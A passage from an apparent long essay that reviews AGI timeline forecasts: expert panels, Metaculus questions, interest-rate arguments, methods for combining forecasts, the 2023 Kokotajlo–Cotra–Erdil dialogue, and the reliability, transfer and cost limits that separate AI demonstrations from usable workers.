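| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The chance of AGI by the headline date of 2050 is therefore about 40%, because that date excludes the one-fifth chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. Interpolating linearly between the rows for 2050 and 2065 puts the unconditional median around 2057. For superforecasters, including the chance of AGI after 2100 or never gives a 40% chance by 2047, about double what the tournament's superforecasters gave for 2050. The two groups judged different definitions of AGI, but the change is large enough that growing confidence in AI probably explains some of it.

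The percentiles also make the panel look more united than it is, because they describe the typical expert's own uncertainty and leave out the disagreement between experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the variation in forecasts across the panel's questions. If that holds for AGI, and the distributions are roughly normal, the combined forecasts would be spread about √2 times as widely as the typical expert's, and their middle half would cover about 37 years instead of 26.

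The definition requires AGI to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces, in addition to meeting the standards of skill and availability set out earlier. A footnote describes the event differently, as AI outperforming the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

A vote of the panel decides the question, so a panellist has to predict colleagues' opinions as well as AI progress. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks the others will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2040. An earlier report misstated a result by confusing predictions about what panellists would say with the panellists' own views, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel. The institute corrected the report after readers, including titotal, pointed out the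 error. Before this survey closed, METR had already measured an 80% time horizon within the panel's predicted range for the end of 2026, so the panel may also be too cautious about progress in general.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time. The site combines these forecasts into a community forecast, giving more weight to recent ones. Its two best-known questions about AGI each require one unified AI system to pass four tests.

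| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad set of exam questions |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
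| Physical or visual skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |
| Median in October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Median in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The 2022 medians come from Hadshar's comparison, and the 2026 medians come from Metaculus's list of questions. Forecasts of this kind had already changed a lot before 2022, and Sarma and colleagues describe a fall from about 50 years away to about five.

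The median for weakly general AI has barely moved since 2022, although AI has improved greatly. One probable reason is that the question depends on somebody running and documenting some odd tests on a single system, so the median partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to do that. No company has much reason to limit its model to 100 hours of a 1984 Atari game, and the Loebner Prize no longer exists.

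The forecast arrival of the first general AI system came eight years closer in less than four years. Some of that could be due to a change in who was forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that an average can move when different people take part, even if nobody changes their mind. People who find short timelines convincing may also be more interested in answering questions about AGI.

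Comparing Metaculus with the tournament shows how large such a difference could be. The tournament also asked about an "advanced AI" system, using three tests close to those in Metaculus's harder question and *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060. Metaculus's median on the same day was 2040, even though its version looks at least as hard. The tournament's forecasters also knew about the other forecasts. One team's written arguments cited Metaculus, Cotra's update and the AI Impacts survey, so agreement among these sources would be weaker evidence than it seems.

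Neither Metaculus question has resolved, so there are no results yet to check the forecasts against. Forecasters who do well on questions that close within a year may have no particular skill at dating an event decades away. Real-money prediction markets would give traders a reason to correct mistakes, but few people want to tie up money for years. The wait also lowers prices unless the market pays interest on stakes. If savings earn 4% a year, a contract with a 50% chance of paying $1 in 15 years is worth only 0.5/1.04¹⁵, or 28 cents, and anyone who reads that price as a probability gets 28% instead of 50%. When there is little trading, a few determined buyers can also move the price a long way.

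### Interest rates and bond yields

Bond markets are anything but thin. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, argues that they should already reflect any widespread belief that transformative AI is near. If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have less reason to save too. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A standard formula for the real rate is:

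*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Here ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. The three economists concluded that long-term real interest rates were too low for investors to be placing a high probability on transformative AI arriving soon.

An illustrative calculation shows what this can rule out. Suppose that ρ is 1%, δ is zero, γ is 1 and growth is normally 2%, so a 30-year bond has a real yield of 3%. If AI raises growth to 10% after the first ten years, growth averages 7.3% over the life of the bond. Investors who give this a probability *p* will pay the following for a promise of $1 in 30 years:

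price = (1 − *p*) × e^(−0.03 × 30) + *p* × e^(−0.083 × 30)

| Probability of the boom | Real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20% chance of a boom adds only about 0.6 percentage points to long-term real rates. Investors value a bond mainly for what it pays in futures without a boom, when they will need the money more, so a modest chance of a boom has little effect on its price. Even a 20% chance of an unlimited boom or of extinction could add no more than −ln(0.8)/30, or 0.74 points. Government deficits, central-bank policy and demand for safe assets can easily change long-term rates by that much. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think a boom within a decade or so is close to certain, but they are compatible with investors expecting a one in five chance.

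The argument also assumes that the people who set bond prices expect to share in the boom. If the gains go mainly to the owners of AI companies while workers expect lower wages, those workers have a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. A few well-informed investors may not be able to correct the price, because betting against long-term bonds can lose money for years before AI arrives, and if AI causes human extinction, they won't be alive to spend their winnings.

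Later work examines changes in yields rather than their level, because deficits and demand for safe assets seldom change much within a few days. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors came to expect less growth, or saw extremes such as extinction or an economy without scarcity as less likely.

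That would be an odd response to impressive new AI, but price changes depend on how a release compares with what investors expected, and they may have expected even more. There were also few major releases in those two years, and other economic news moved yields at the same time. A change in yield also can't be converted into a date without further assumptions, because a small chance of a boom in five years can have the same effect on a 30-year bond as a larger chance of one in twenty years.

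## Combining the estimates and deciding how much probability falls after 2100

The median dates in the previous sections run from about 2030 to the 2390s. A forecaster who sees merit in several methods has to combine their results into one distribution. The way they are combined has a fairly small effect on the probability of AGI in the next few years, but a large effect on the probability that it comes after 2100.

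### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

One way to merge forecasts is to average the probabilities they give for a particular date. Another is to average the dates they give for a particular percentile, such as the 90th.

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI between 2030 and 2040 and another expects it between 2080 and 2120, each treating every date in their range as equally likely. With equal weights, averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of AGI in the 2030s and a 25% chance after 2100. Averaging their percentiles instead spreads the probability evenly from 2055 to 2080, which leaves none after 2100 and puts all of it in years when both forecasters think AGI won't arrive.

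Averaging probabilities keeps wide tails because any date that one forecaster considers possible stays possible. The variance of the result is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance between their means. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of about 34 years. Averaging percentiles gives 7 years because it leaves out the distance between the two forecasts.

Averaging percentiles makes sense for repeated measurements of one quantity, but AGI forecasts, like Cotra's anchors, mostly come from rival theories. When two theories predict different dates, there is little reason to favor a date halfway between them.

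### Allowing for a model that is wrong

The same logic applies to a single model that might be wrong. If a forecaster gives the model a probability *w* of being essentially right, then:

P(after 2100) = *w* × P(after 2100 if the model is right) + (1 − *w*) × P(after 2100 if it is wrong)

The AI Futures Project combines its own methods in a weighted mixture. Since August 2026 it has estimated when the automated coder will arrive in three ways: from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from "coding uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. The three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But all three rely on the same projections of computing power and the same account of how AI speeds up research, so an error in either would make all three dates wrong. Kokotajlo also chose the parameters for each method, and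 Lifland and colleagues concede that they may have unconsciously leaned towards numbers that confirmed their existing views.

The forecasters adjust the model's results by hand. With Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He would have got about the same result by giving the model a weight of 89% and reserving the other 11% for futures with no automated coder before 2035, since 0.89 × 70% is 62% and 0.89 × 90% is 80%.

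Lifland made a similar adjustment in April 2025. The two versions of the *AI 2027* model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete. Critics later found errors in the model, and correcting them brought one version's median close to his.

This allowance should grow the further ahead the forecast looks. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's series starts in 2019, so in 2026 the rule supports extending it to about 2033. Their simulations run past 2050, but they say they wouldn't confidently extrapolate the trend for thirty years. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the probability of AGI after 2100 from the model alone.

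### The 2023 exchange

In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil compared their forecasts in a written dialogue titled *AI Timelines*, the same title as Karnofsky's essay. They forecast when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from models of training compute, but their medians were nine years apart. This was partly because they disagreed about whether AI would reach the milestone while companies could still scale up quickly by spending more on already available chips. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years and gave the milestone a 25% chance of arriving by then. Kokotajlo's median implies a chance of about 50%. After those three or four years, more computing power would require new data centres and chip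 factories, which would slow progress. A forecaster who thinks AI will probably not reach the milestone before this slowdown therefore has to put the median well after the slowdown begins.

Erdil disagreed with both of them about how far to trust such models. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's takeoff model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he were sure of that, he said, his forecast would be much like Cotra's. If the framework was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

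He was also cautious in general about arguments for extraordinary conclusions. He doubts his ability to judge them, so he moves only part of the way toward the conclusion. He compared this to a gambler who bets less than their own model implies because the market may be more accurate. Cotra's evolution anchor was his example of how easily he could miss something. He had accepted it as an upper limit before noticing that it ignored a selection effect, because observers can study how much computation evolution took only on planets where it produced intelligence. The correction turned out not to matter, but he hadn't known that in advance. Kokotajlo thought that distrusting a conclusion because it sounds wild was a poor guide compared with building models and debating them.

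Erdil gave a one in three chance that the wait would be more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would be more than 175. A simple curve for the probability that the event still hasn't happened after *t* years nearly reproduces his numbers:

S(*t*) = 40/(40 + *t*)

It gives a 50% chance that nothing has happened after 40 years, 35% after 75 and 19% after 175. He may have been counting from 2030 instead of 2023, but replacing 40 with 35 to allow for this only lowers the last two figures to 32% and 17%. The curve has the same form as Laplace's rule. The yearly hazard rate starts at about 2.5% and halves after 40 years, and if nothing has happened by then, the median further wait is 80 years.

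The curve also fits what Erdil said about compute models. If he put a 50% chance on Cotra's framework being right, and she put a 50% chance on the milestone arriving in the first 13 years, the framework contributes 25% to his forecast for those years. The curve gives 13/53, also about 25%, so he must have thought the milestone had almost no chance of arriving that soon if the framework was wrong. If the framework leaves almost no chance of a wait longer than 175 years, he must also have put about a 40% chance on such a wait if the framework was wrong, to reach his overall estimate of one in five.

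Kokotajlo asked Erdil why, if ordinary engineering was going to finish the job some time after 2030, it would take 30 years rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that he was stating the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition. He had a limited argument against 300 years, which was that better hardware, better software and economic growth would allow so much more computing power over that period that he found failure fairly implausible. Against 3 years, he said that a long wait was the natural default for a technology that people think is possible but have no concrete plan to build.

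### A worked mixture

To see how much Erdil's kind of doubt matters, suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 combines his curve with a model that extrapolates current trends. In this illustrative trend model, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution. The median wait is 6 years and the standard deviation is 0.8 on the natural-log scale, so there is about a two in three chance that AGI takes between 2.7 and 13 years. The end of 2100 is 74 years away, and the two probabilities of a longer wait are:

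Trend model: 1 − Φ(ln(74/6)/0.8) = 1 − Φ(3.14) ≈ 0.1%

Curve: 40/(40 + 74) ≈ 35%

The table shows averages of the two sets of probabilities.

| Weight on the trend model | Median wait | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 years | 31% | 96% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 7 years | 26% | 84% | 7% |
| 50% | 11 years | 20% | 67% | 18% |
| 0% | 40 years | 9% | 38% | 35% |

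Lowering the weight on the trend model from 80% to 50% reduces the chance of AGI by 2030 by only 6 percentage points, but it multiplies the chance of AGI after 2100 by two and a half. Nearly all the probability after 2100 comes from the curve, which gives 35% to those years, so the combined probability is close to 35% multiplied by the chance that the trend model is wrong. Refining the trend model hardly changes that result.

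Kokotajlo's question matters here because the result depends heavily on the 40 in the curve. With equal weights, replacing it with 3 lowers the chance of AGI after 2100 from 18% to 2%, and replacing it with 300 raises the chance to 40%. Davidson's calendar-year estimate is close to the 300-year version because his formula has the same form, with 368 in place of 40 when the count starts in January 2026. The equal mixture's 18% is close to the one-fifth chance that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel left for AGI after 2100 or never, but it would not be close with 3 or 300 in the curve.

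Averaging percentiles would give a median of 23 years and a 23% chance of AGI after 2100. That chance is higher than the 18% from averaging probabilities because the curve's late percentiles are so distant that they dominate the average. Taking the geometric mean of the waiting times, which limits their influence, gives a median of 15 years and an 11% chance. So averaging percentiles can give either a larger or a smaller chance of a late date than averaging probabilities, depending on the scale used.

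### What could delay AGI past 2100

Growth in computing power may slow before AGI arrives. A slowdown spreads the later part of a forecast over more years, according to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog. But even at 1.25-fold a year, the lowest rate in Kwa's projection, computing power would grow about 12,000-fold between 2058 and 2100.

Missing ideas are a stronger reason to expect AGI late, because nobody can say how long they will take to find. In 2023 Erdil and Cotra both doubted that AI would soon learn unfamiliar things as efficiently as people do. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah and can still run companies, whereas AI transfers its skills much less widely. Erdil expected AI systems to excel at some tasks and have bizarre gaps in others, and cited reports that GPT-4 couldn't play noughts and crosses.

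Cotra agreed about the weakness but thought developers could work around it by training AI directly on AI research. She compared such a system to a grizzly bear, which catches salmon by instinct without needing to be a good general learner. These automated researchers might then find the missing ideas. Kokotajlo added that deep learning had overcome one supposedly fatal limitation after another for a decade. That record is good evidence that any particular obstacle critics name can be overcome, but weaker evidence that there isn't an obstacle nobody has noticed.

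A forecast can also allow for delays by multiplying the expected wait, which is how Erdil would apply Hofstadter's law. The law, a joke by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is that work always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil noted that if human-level AI arrives around 2037, the wait will have been more than twice as long as Moravec predicted in 1988.

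Kokotajlo would add about three years instead. He thinks the law applies when people imagine a series of steps and forget what can go wrong between them, but not when they extrapolate a trend. For example, people don't halve the slope when they project decades of exponential progress in computer chips. He said he had already made the correction where it was needed. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027.

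Even with Erdil's method, it is hard to stretch a short forecast to 2100. Doubling a six-year wait three times gives 48 years, or about 2074. A trend model with a six-year median would leave a 10% chance after 2100 only if its standard deviation rose from 0.8 to almost 2, so that an error of one standard deviation multiplied the wait by seven. Errors that large suggest that the model is wrong altogether, and the mixture already allows for that.

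War, regulation or a deliberate pause could delay AGI even if research would allow it sooner. A war over Taiwan, for example, could cut off the West's largest source of advanced chips. Cotra expected that as a technology becomes important, more people get a say in it, so companies become more careful and governments regulate, even without a campaign to slow AI down. Kokotajlo admitted in 2023 that he had assumed governments and companies wouldn't delay AI by more than a year. He mostly stood by that assumption, though he hoped they would delay it by several years or more.

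Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments stop all progress for ten years, starting at the end of 2026. In the trend model, this moves the median wait from 6 years to about 9 but leaves the chance of AGI after 2100 near 0.1%. A ban or the damage from a war would have to last about 70 years to raise that chance much. A 5% probability of such a delay would add about 5 percentage points to it. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts leave out deliberate delay, so anyone planning with them needs to add an allowance for it.

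The last reason is a demanding definition of the event, such as the automation of every occupation. Kokotajlo and Cotra expected AI to meet all the plausible definitions of AGI within a few years of one another, because progress would be so fast by then. In that case, a stricter definition delays the forecast date by at most a few years, but it can add decades if progress is slow.

Forecasts of superintelligence have especially long tails. According to one reader's summary of the AI Futures Project's figures for January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval was 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's was 2028 to 2165, so each gave a 10% chance of a later date. These tails are hard to reconcile with the group's other estimates. A few weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 6% chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050. Combined with his 10% tail, that implies at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and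 still hasn't led to superintelligence 145 years later, which seems high for someone who expects automated research to speed up progress dramatically. The 6% also conflicts with his January chart for top-expert-dominating AI, which gave more than a 10% chance of a date after 2050. Forecasters probably think much less about the far tail than about the median.

### Evidence since 2023

AI has progressed faster than Erdil expected in the 2023 exchange. In his median scenario, AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after five years, and a single AI company might have revenue of about $30 billion a year after ten. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, less than two years after the exchange. A commenter on the exchange calculated in early 2025 that OpenAI was on course for $30 billion in revenue in 2026.

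In a follow-up comment that is evidently his, Erdil responded with a fairly small change, moving his median for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years away to 30. AI revenue and reasoning had exceeded his expectations, but he thought AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long tasks had improved only about as fast as before. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord put Erdil's median at 2045. If Erdil's distribution has kept its shape, that median puts roughly 20% of the probability after 2100, down from 34% in 2023.

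Cotra also shortened her timelines. By early 2025, AI's performance on programming tasks that take people a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she had also expected AI assistants that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use them, and they hadn't appeared. If they had, she wrote, her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo's record gives Hofstadter's law some support. In November 2023 his median for AGI was 2027, about four years away. If his April 2026 median of around mid-2029 is right, the wait from 2023 will be about 40% longer than he expected. That increase is closer to his own correction of "add three years" than to a doubling.

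Forecasters' dates have moved in both directions since 2023. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks researchers who have published at least two dated forecasts for roughly the same event. Most moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, and several then moved to later ones during 2025. Everyone who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) reports that its author's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%.

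How much the new evidence should reduce the chance of a very late date depends on what kind of work it covers. If the evidence is four times as likely when the trend model is right as when the model is wrong, a forecaster who began with equal weights should now give the trend model 80%, which lowers the chance of AGI after 2100 from 18% to 7%. But progress is clearest on tasks that are easy to check, and a missing idea could hold AI back on other work without affecting those tasks much, so a factor of four looks high for benchmark results alone. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its review *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), considers the year's evidence for short timelines less decisive than it first appears. It lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

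### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a broad distribution instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow forecast requires great confidence that the others are wrong. Many of those people have broad distributions themselves, including Kokotajlo, whom the public associates with a single year. Ord suggests that mixing the three forecasts from 2023 would be a reasonable choice. With equal weights, Erdil's curve alone would contribute about 11 percentage points to the chance of a date after 2100.

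Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. His forecast is close to the equal mixture in the table, which has a median of 11 years and a 14% chance of a wait longer than a century.

He concludes from this that governments should prepare for AI that arrives soon, but that projects that take years to produce results can still be worthwhile. A book, for example, might need five years to have an effect. Since he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

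One critic accepted the broad distribution but disagreed with the advice. He thought most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on short timelines, because AI that arrives early would be more dangerous and planning is easier for a world that resembles today's. He also gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. Another critic said that Ord's milestone was too vague and that people would argue for years about whether AI "could take over". Ord agreed that it was vague but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose of estimating how long people have to prepare.

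Ord's argument from disagreement also depends on whose opinions a forecaster combines. It is a good reason to distrust a forecast that puts almost no probability after 2100, but it can't settle whether that probability should be 5% or 20%.

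## Why a successful demonstration is not yet a usable worker

Forecasters can look at the same AI result and disagree by decades about how long the remaining work will take. An AI system that completes a task in a demonstration may still be a poor employee. Employees have to succeed nearly every time, cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar problems, and get better at the job. An AI system also has to do this cheaply enough to be worth using.

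### Reliability

METR's headline time horizons allow AI to fail half the time. Few employers would accept that, so horizons at higher success rates matter more for paid work. Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate them in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so that the chance of failure is the same in every minute of human working time. The success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *h* as its half-life:

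P(success on a task of length *t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The horizon at a success rate *p* is therefore *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5, where *h* is the 50% horizon. At 80%, this is (0.223/0.693) × *h*, or about 0.32*h*.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 12 hours | Doublings needed to get back to 12 hours | Time at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1.6 | 7 months |
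| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2.7 | 11 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 10 minutes | 6.1 | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 1 minute | 9.4 | just over 3 years |

The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be much wider than Ord's formula predicts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's original tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The formula predicts 93 minutes. Older models had already reached about 27 minutes, so the record at 50% came with almost no gain at 80%. If we fit a logistic curve of the kind METR uses to these two points, the 99% horizon is about seven seconds, compared with four minutes under Ord's formula. Neither 99% figure is a measurement, but the difference between them shows that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to the length of tasks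 a model can complete with near-perfect reliability.

Ord has since given up the constant failure rate, concluding in 2026 that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy, it completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. This means 75% of the attempts that survive the first hour also survive the second, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. Running the AI repeatedly on the same tasks can distinguish a falling failure rate from a mix of easy and hard tasks.

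An employer has to have all of an AI's work checked if its failures are random, but if it always fails on the same tasks, the employer can find out which ones they are and hand over the rest. On METR's two-hour tasks, GPT-5 reliably succeeds at some, reliably fails at others and is unpredictable on the rest, which suggests that both kinds of failure occur.

One newer test measures consistency directly. AI has to find figures in real spreadsheets and reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model could have a 91% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. It could also be perfectly reliable on five questions in eight and much less reliable on the others, which would be more useful to a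 firm that could tell the questions apart.

### The nines and self-driving cars

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has achieved one "nine" of reliability. He said that getting to 99% takes about as much work again, as does each further nine, and that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in roughly five years.

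Ord's original formula gives the same pattern. Cutting the failure rate on a task of fixed length to a tenth requires a horizon about ten times as long. That is 3.3 doublings, which take about 13 months if each takes four months. The wait is about the same whether reliability is rising from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%.

Self-driving cars show how long this can take.

| Year | Stage |
|---|---|
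| 1986 | Carnegie Mellon University begins testing a van that can drive itself |
| 1995 | A Carnegie Mellon car steers itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States |
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving project, which later becomes the company Waymo |
| 2018 | Waymo launches a paid taxi service near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a service without drivers to the public there |
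| Early 2026 | Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas |

The public could first hire a driverless taxi 34 years after the first of these demonstrations, and then only in one area. But the computers of 1986 were far too weak for the job, so much of that wait had little to do with improving reliability. The period since 2009 is a better comparison, because Google had modern hardware and plenty of money. It still took Google 11 years to offer a driverless service to the public and about five more to reach hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

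The 1995 trip shows how far a successful demonstration can be from the reliability that everyday use requires. The car steered itself for 98% of the distance, which left a person to steer one mile in fifty, whereas American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles driven. In the 2023 exchange with Kokotajlo and Erdil, Cotra recalled that vision systems had once seemed good enough for cars except in rare or hostile situations. Handling those situations took much larger systems and a lot of tinkering, and she expected something similar with language models.

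One objection is that mistakes in an office seldom kill anyone. Karpathy's answer was that software has some of the same problem, since one error in a widely used program can expose millions of personal records. Kokotajlo had a better reply to Cotra in 2023, which was that AI doesn't have to avoid every error if it can notice its errors and recover. If AI succeeds on half its attempts and a perfect check catches every failure, seven independent attempts give a 1 − 0.5⁷, or 99.2%, chance of at least one success. Programmers can retry in this way because a failed test, unlike a car collision, can be rerun. This works only if the check is good and the attempts are independent, since retrying doesn't help AI that always fails at a task.

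Kokotajlo conceded that he had underestimated the tedious work of turning a capability into a product. He thought this would push his forecast back by a few years but not change how much computing power AGI needed.

### Work without automatic scoring

Retrying is hardest where no program can recognise a good answer. Training is harder there too, because reinforcement learning needs something to reward. In METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*, an AI agent attempted a small set of real software tasks. Its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. Tests check what the code does, while a reviewer must also judge whether other people can understand and maintain it.

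The same problem appeared in biology in an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, expert teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report with any model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations.

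There is some evidence that AI can handle longer research tasks. METR's assessment of the same model includes a report that the model solves a clear majority of Anthropic's internal research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR still thinks it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research.

### Unfamiliar work and learning on the job

Transfer means applying what one has learned from one kind of task to another. All three forecasters in the 2023 exchange agreed that they would expect AGI sooner if they saw better transfer, such as an AI that trained on one genre of video game and then quickly learned another. Cotra thought language models were poor at learning from examples in their instructions, and saw little improvement. Kokotajlo disagreed, and was willing to bet that GPT-4 was much better at this than GPT-3.

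Transfer seems to have improved since then. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 95% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. But puzzles are much more clearly defined than jobs, and developers can train on thousands of similar ones.

Learning on the job is a separate problem. Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A language model forgets most of what it learned in a session when the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending them away and writing notes for the next beginner, so that nobody learns to play, however good the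 notes get. Patel expected that around 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person.

METR's data give a rough idea of how much familiarity with a project speeds up work. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, a forum essay, discusses a finding that newcomers to a software project took 5 to 18 times as long over its tasks as people who knew it well. A commenter on the essay thinks forecasters should therefore discount horizons based on newcomers' times, so that a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of an experienced employee's time. The same commenter points out that horizons might grow faster when measured in experienced people's time, in which case the discount would shrink as tasks got longer.

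Developers partly avoid the problem by giving AI written notes and company documents to read, which has become fairly cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20 to reread a million stored tokens with the model, so rereading a full million at each of 500 steps would cost $100. But Patel's complaint is about skills that people can't put into words, so written notes can't capture them.

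In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) makes a crude estimate that researchers have a 10% chance of finding a better learning algorithm by 2030. Developers already use more computation to train a model than a human brain performs by the age of 30, so he concludes that AI still lacks the right algorithm. He assumes that finding it could take anything from the total computation developers have used so far, perhaps 10³⁰ FLOP at the upper end, to a limit of 10⁴⁵ FLOP based on evolution, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Growing total computation a thousandfold by 2030 would cover three of those 15 orders, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model. The result depends almost entirely on the upper limit, which has the same weaknesses as Cotra's evolution anchor.

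### Moravec's paradox and the price of AI work

Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, are easy for computers, while tasks that people do without effort, such as seeing and moving, are hard for computers. The usual explanation is that human brains are very efficient at perception and movement because evolution improved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, but poor at arithmetic because evolution has had almost no time to improve it.

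*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that AI's advantage over people in speed and cost shrinks as it takes on work that suits the human brain better, contrary to the common assumption that once AI can do a task, it will soon do it far faster and more cheaply than a person. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks like those of Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that compiles reports. Agents write out long chains of reasoning before each action, which takes a lot of computing power.

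Erdil therefore expects that automating all remote work will take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who now do it. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of only about four million brains. He also calculated that the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each H100, a leading Nvidia chip, or its equivalent. This revenue per chip was close to world output per person and had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, even though models had become much better.

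Prices in 2026 give some evidence for each side. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, for less than a third of the cost. The two models were released less than three months apart. So agentic work can get cheaper very quickly once AI can do it. But Erdil's claim is about the hardest tasks that AI has only just learned to do, and companies usually use their most expensive models for those.

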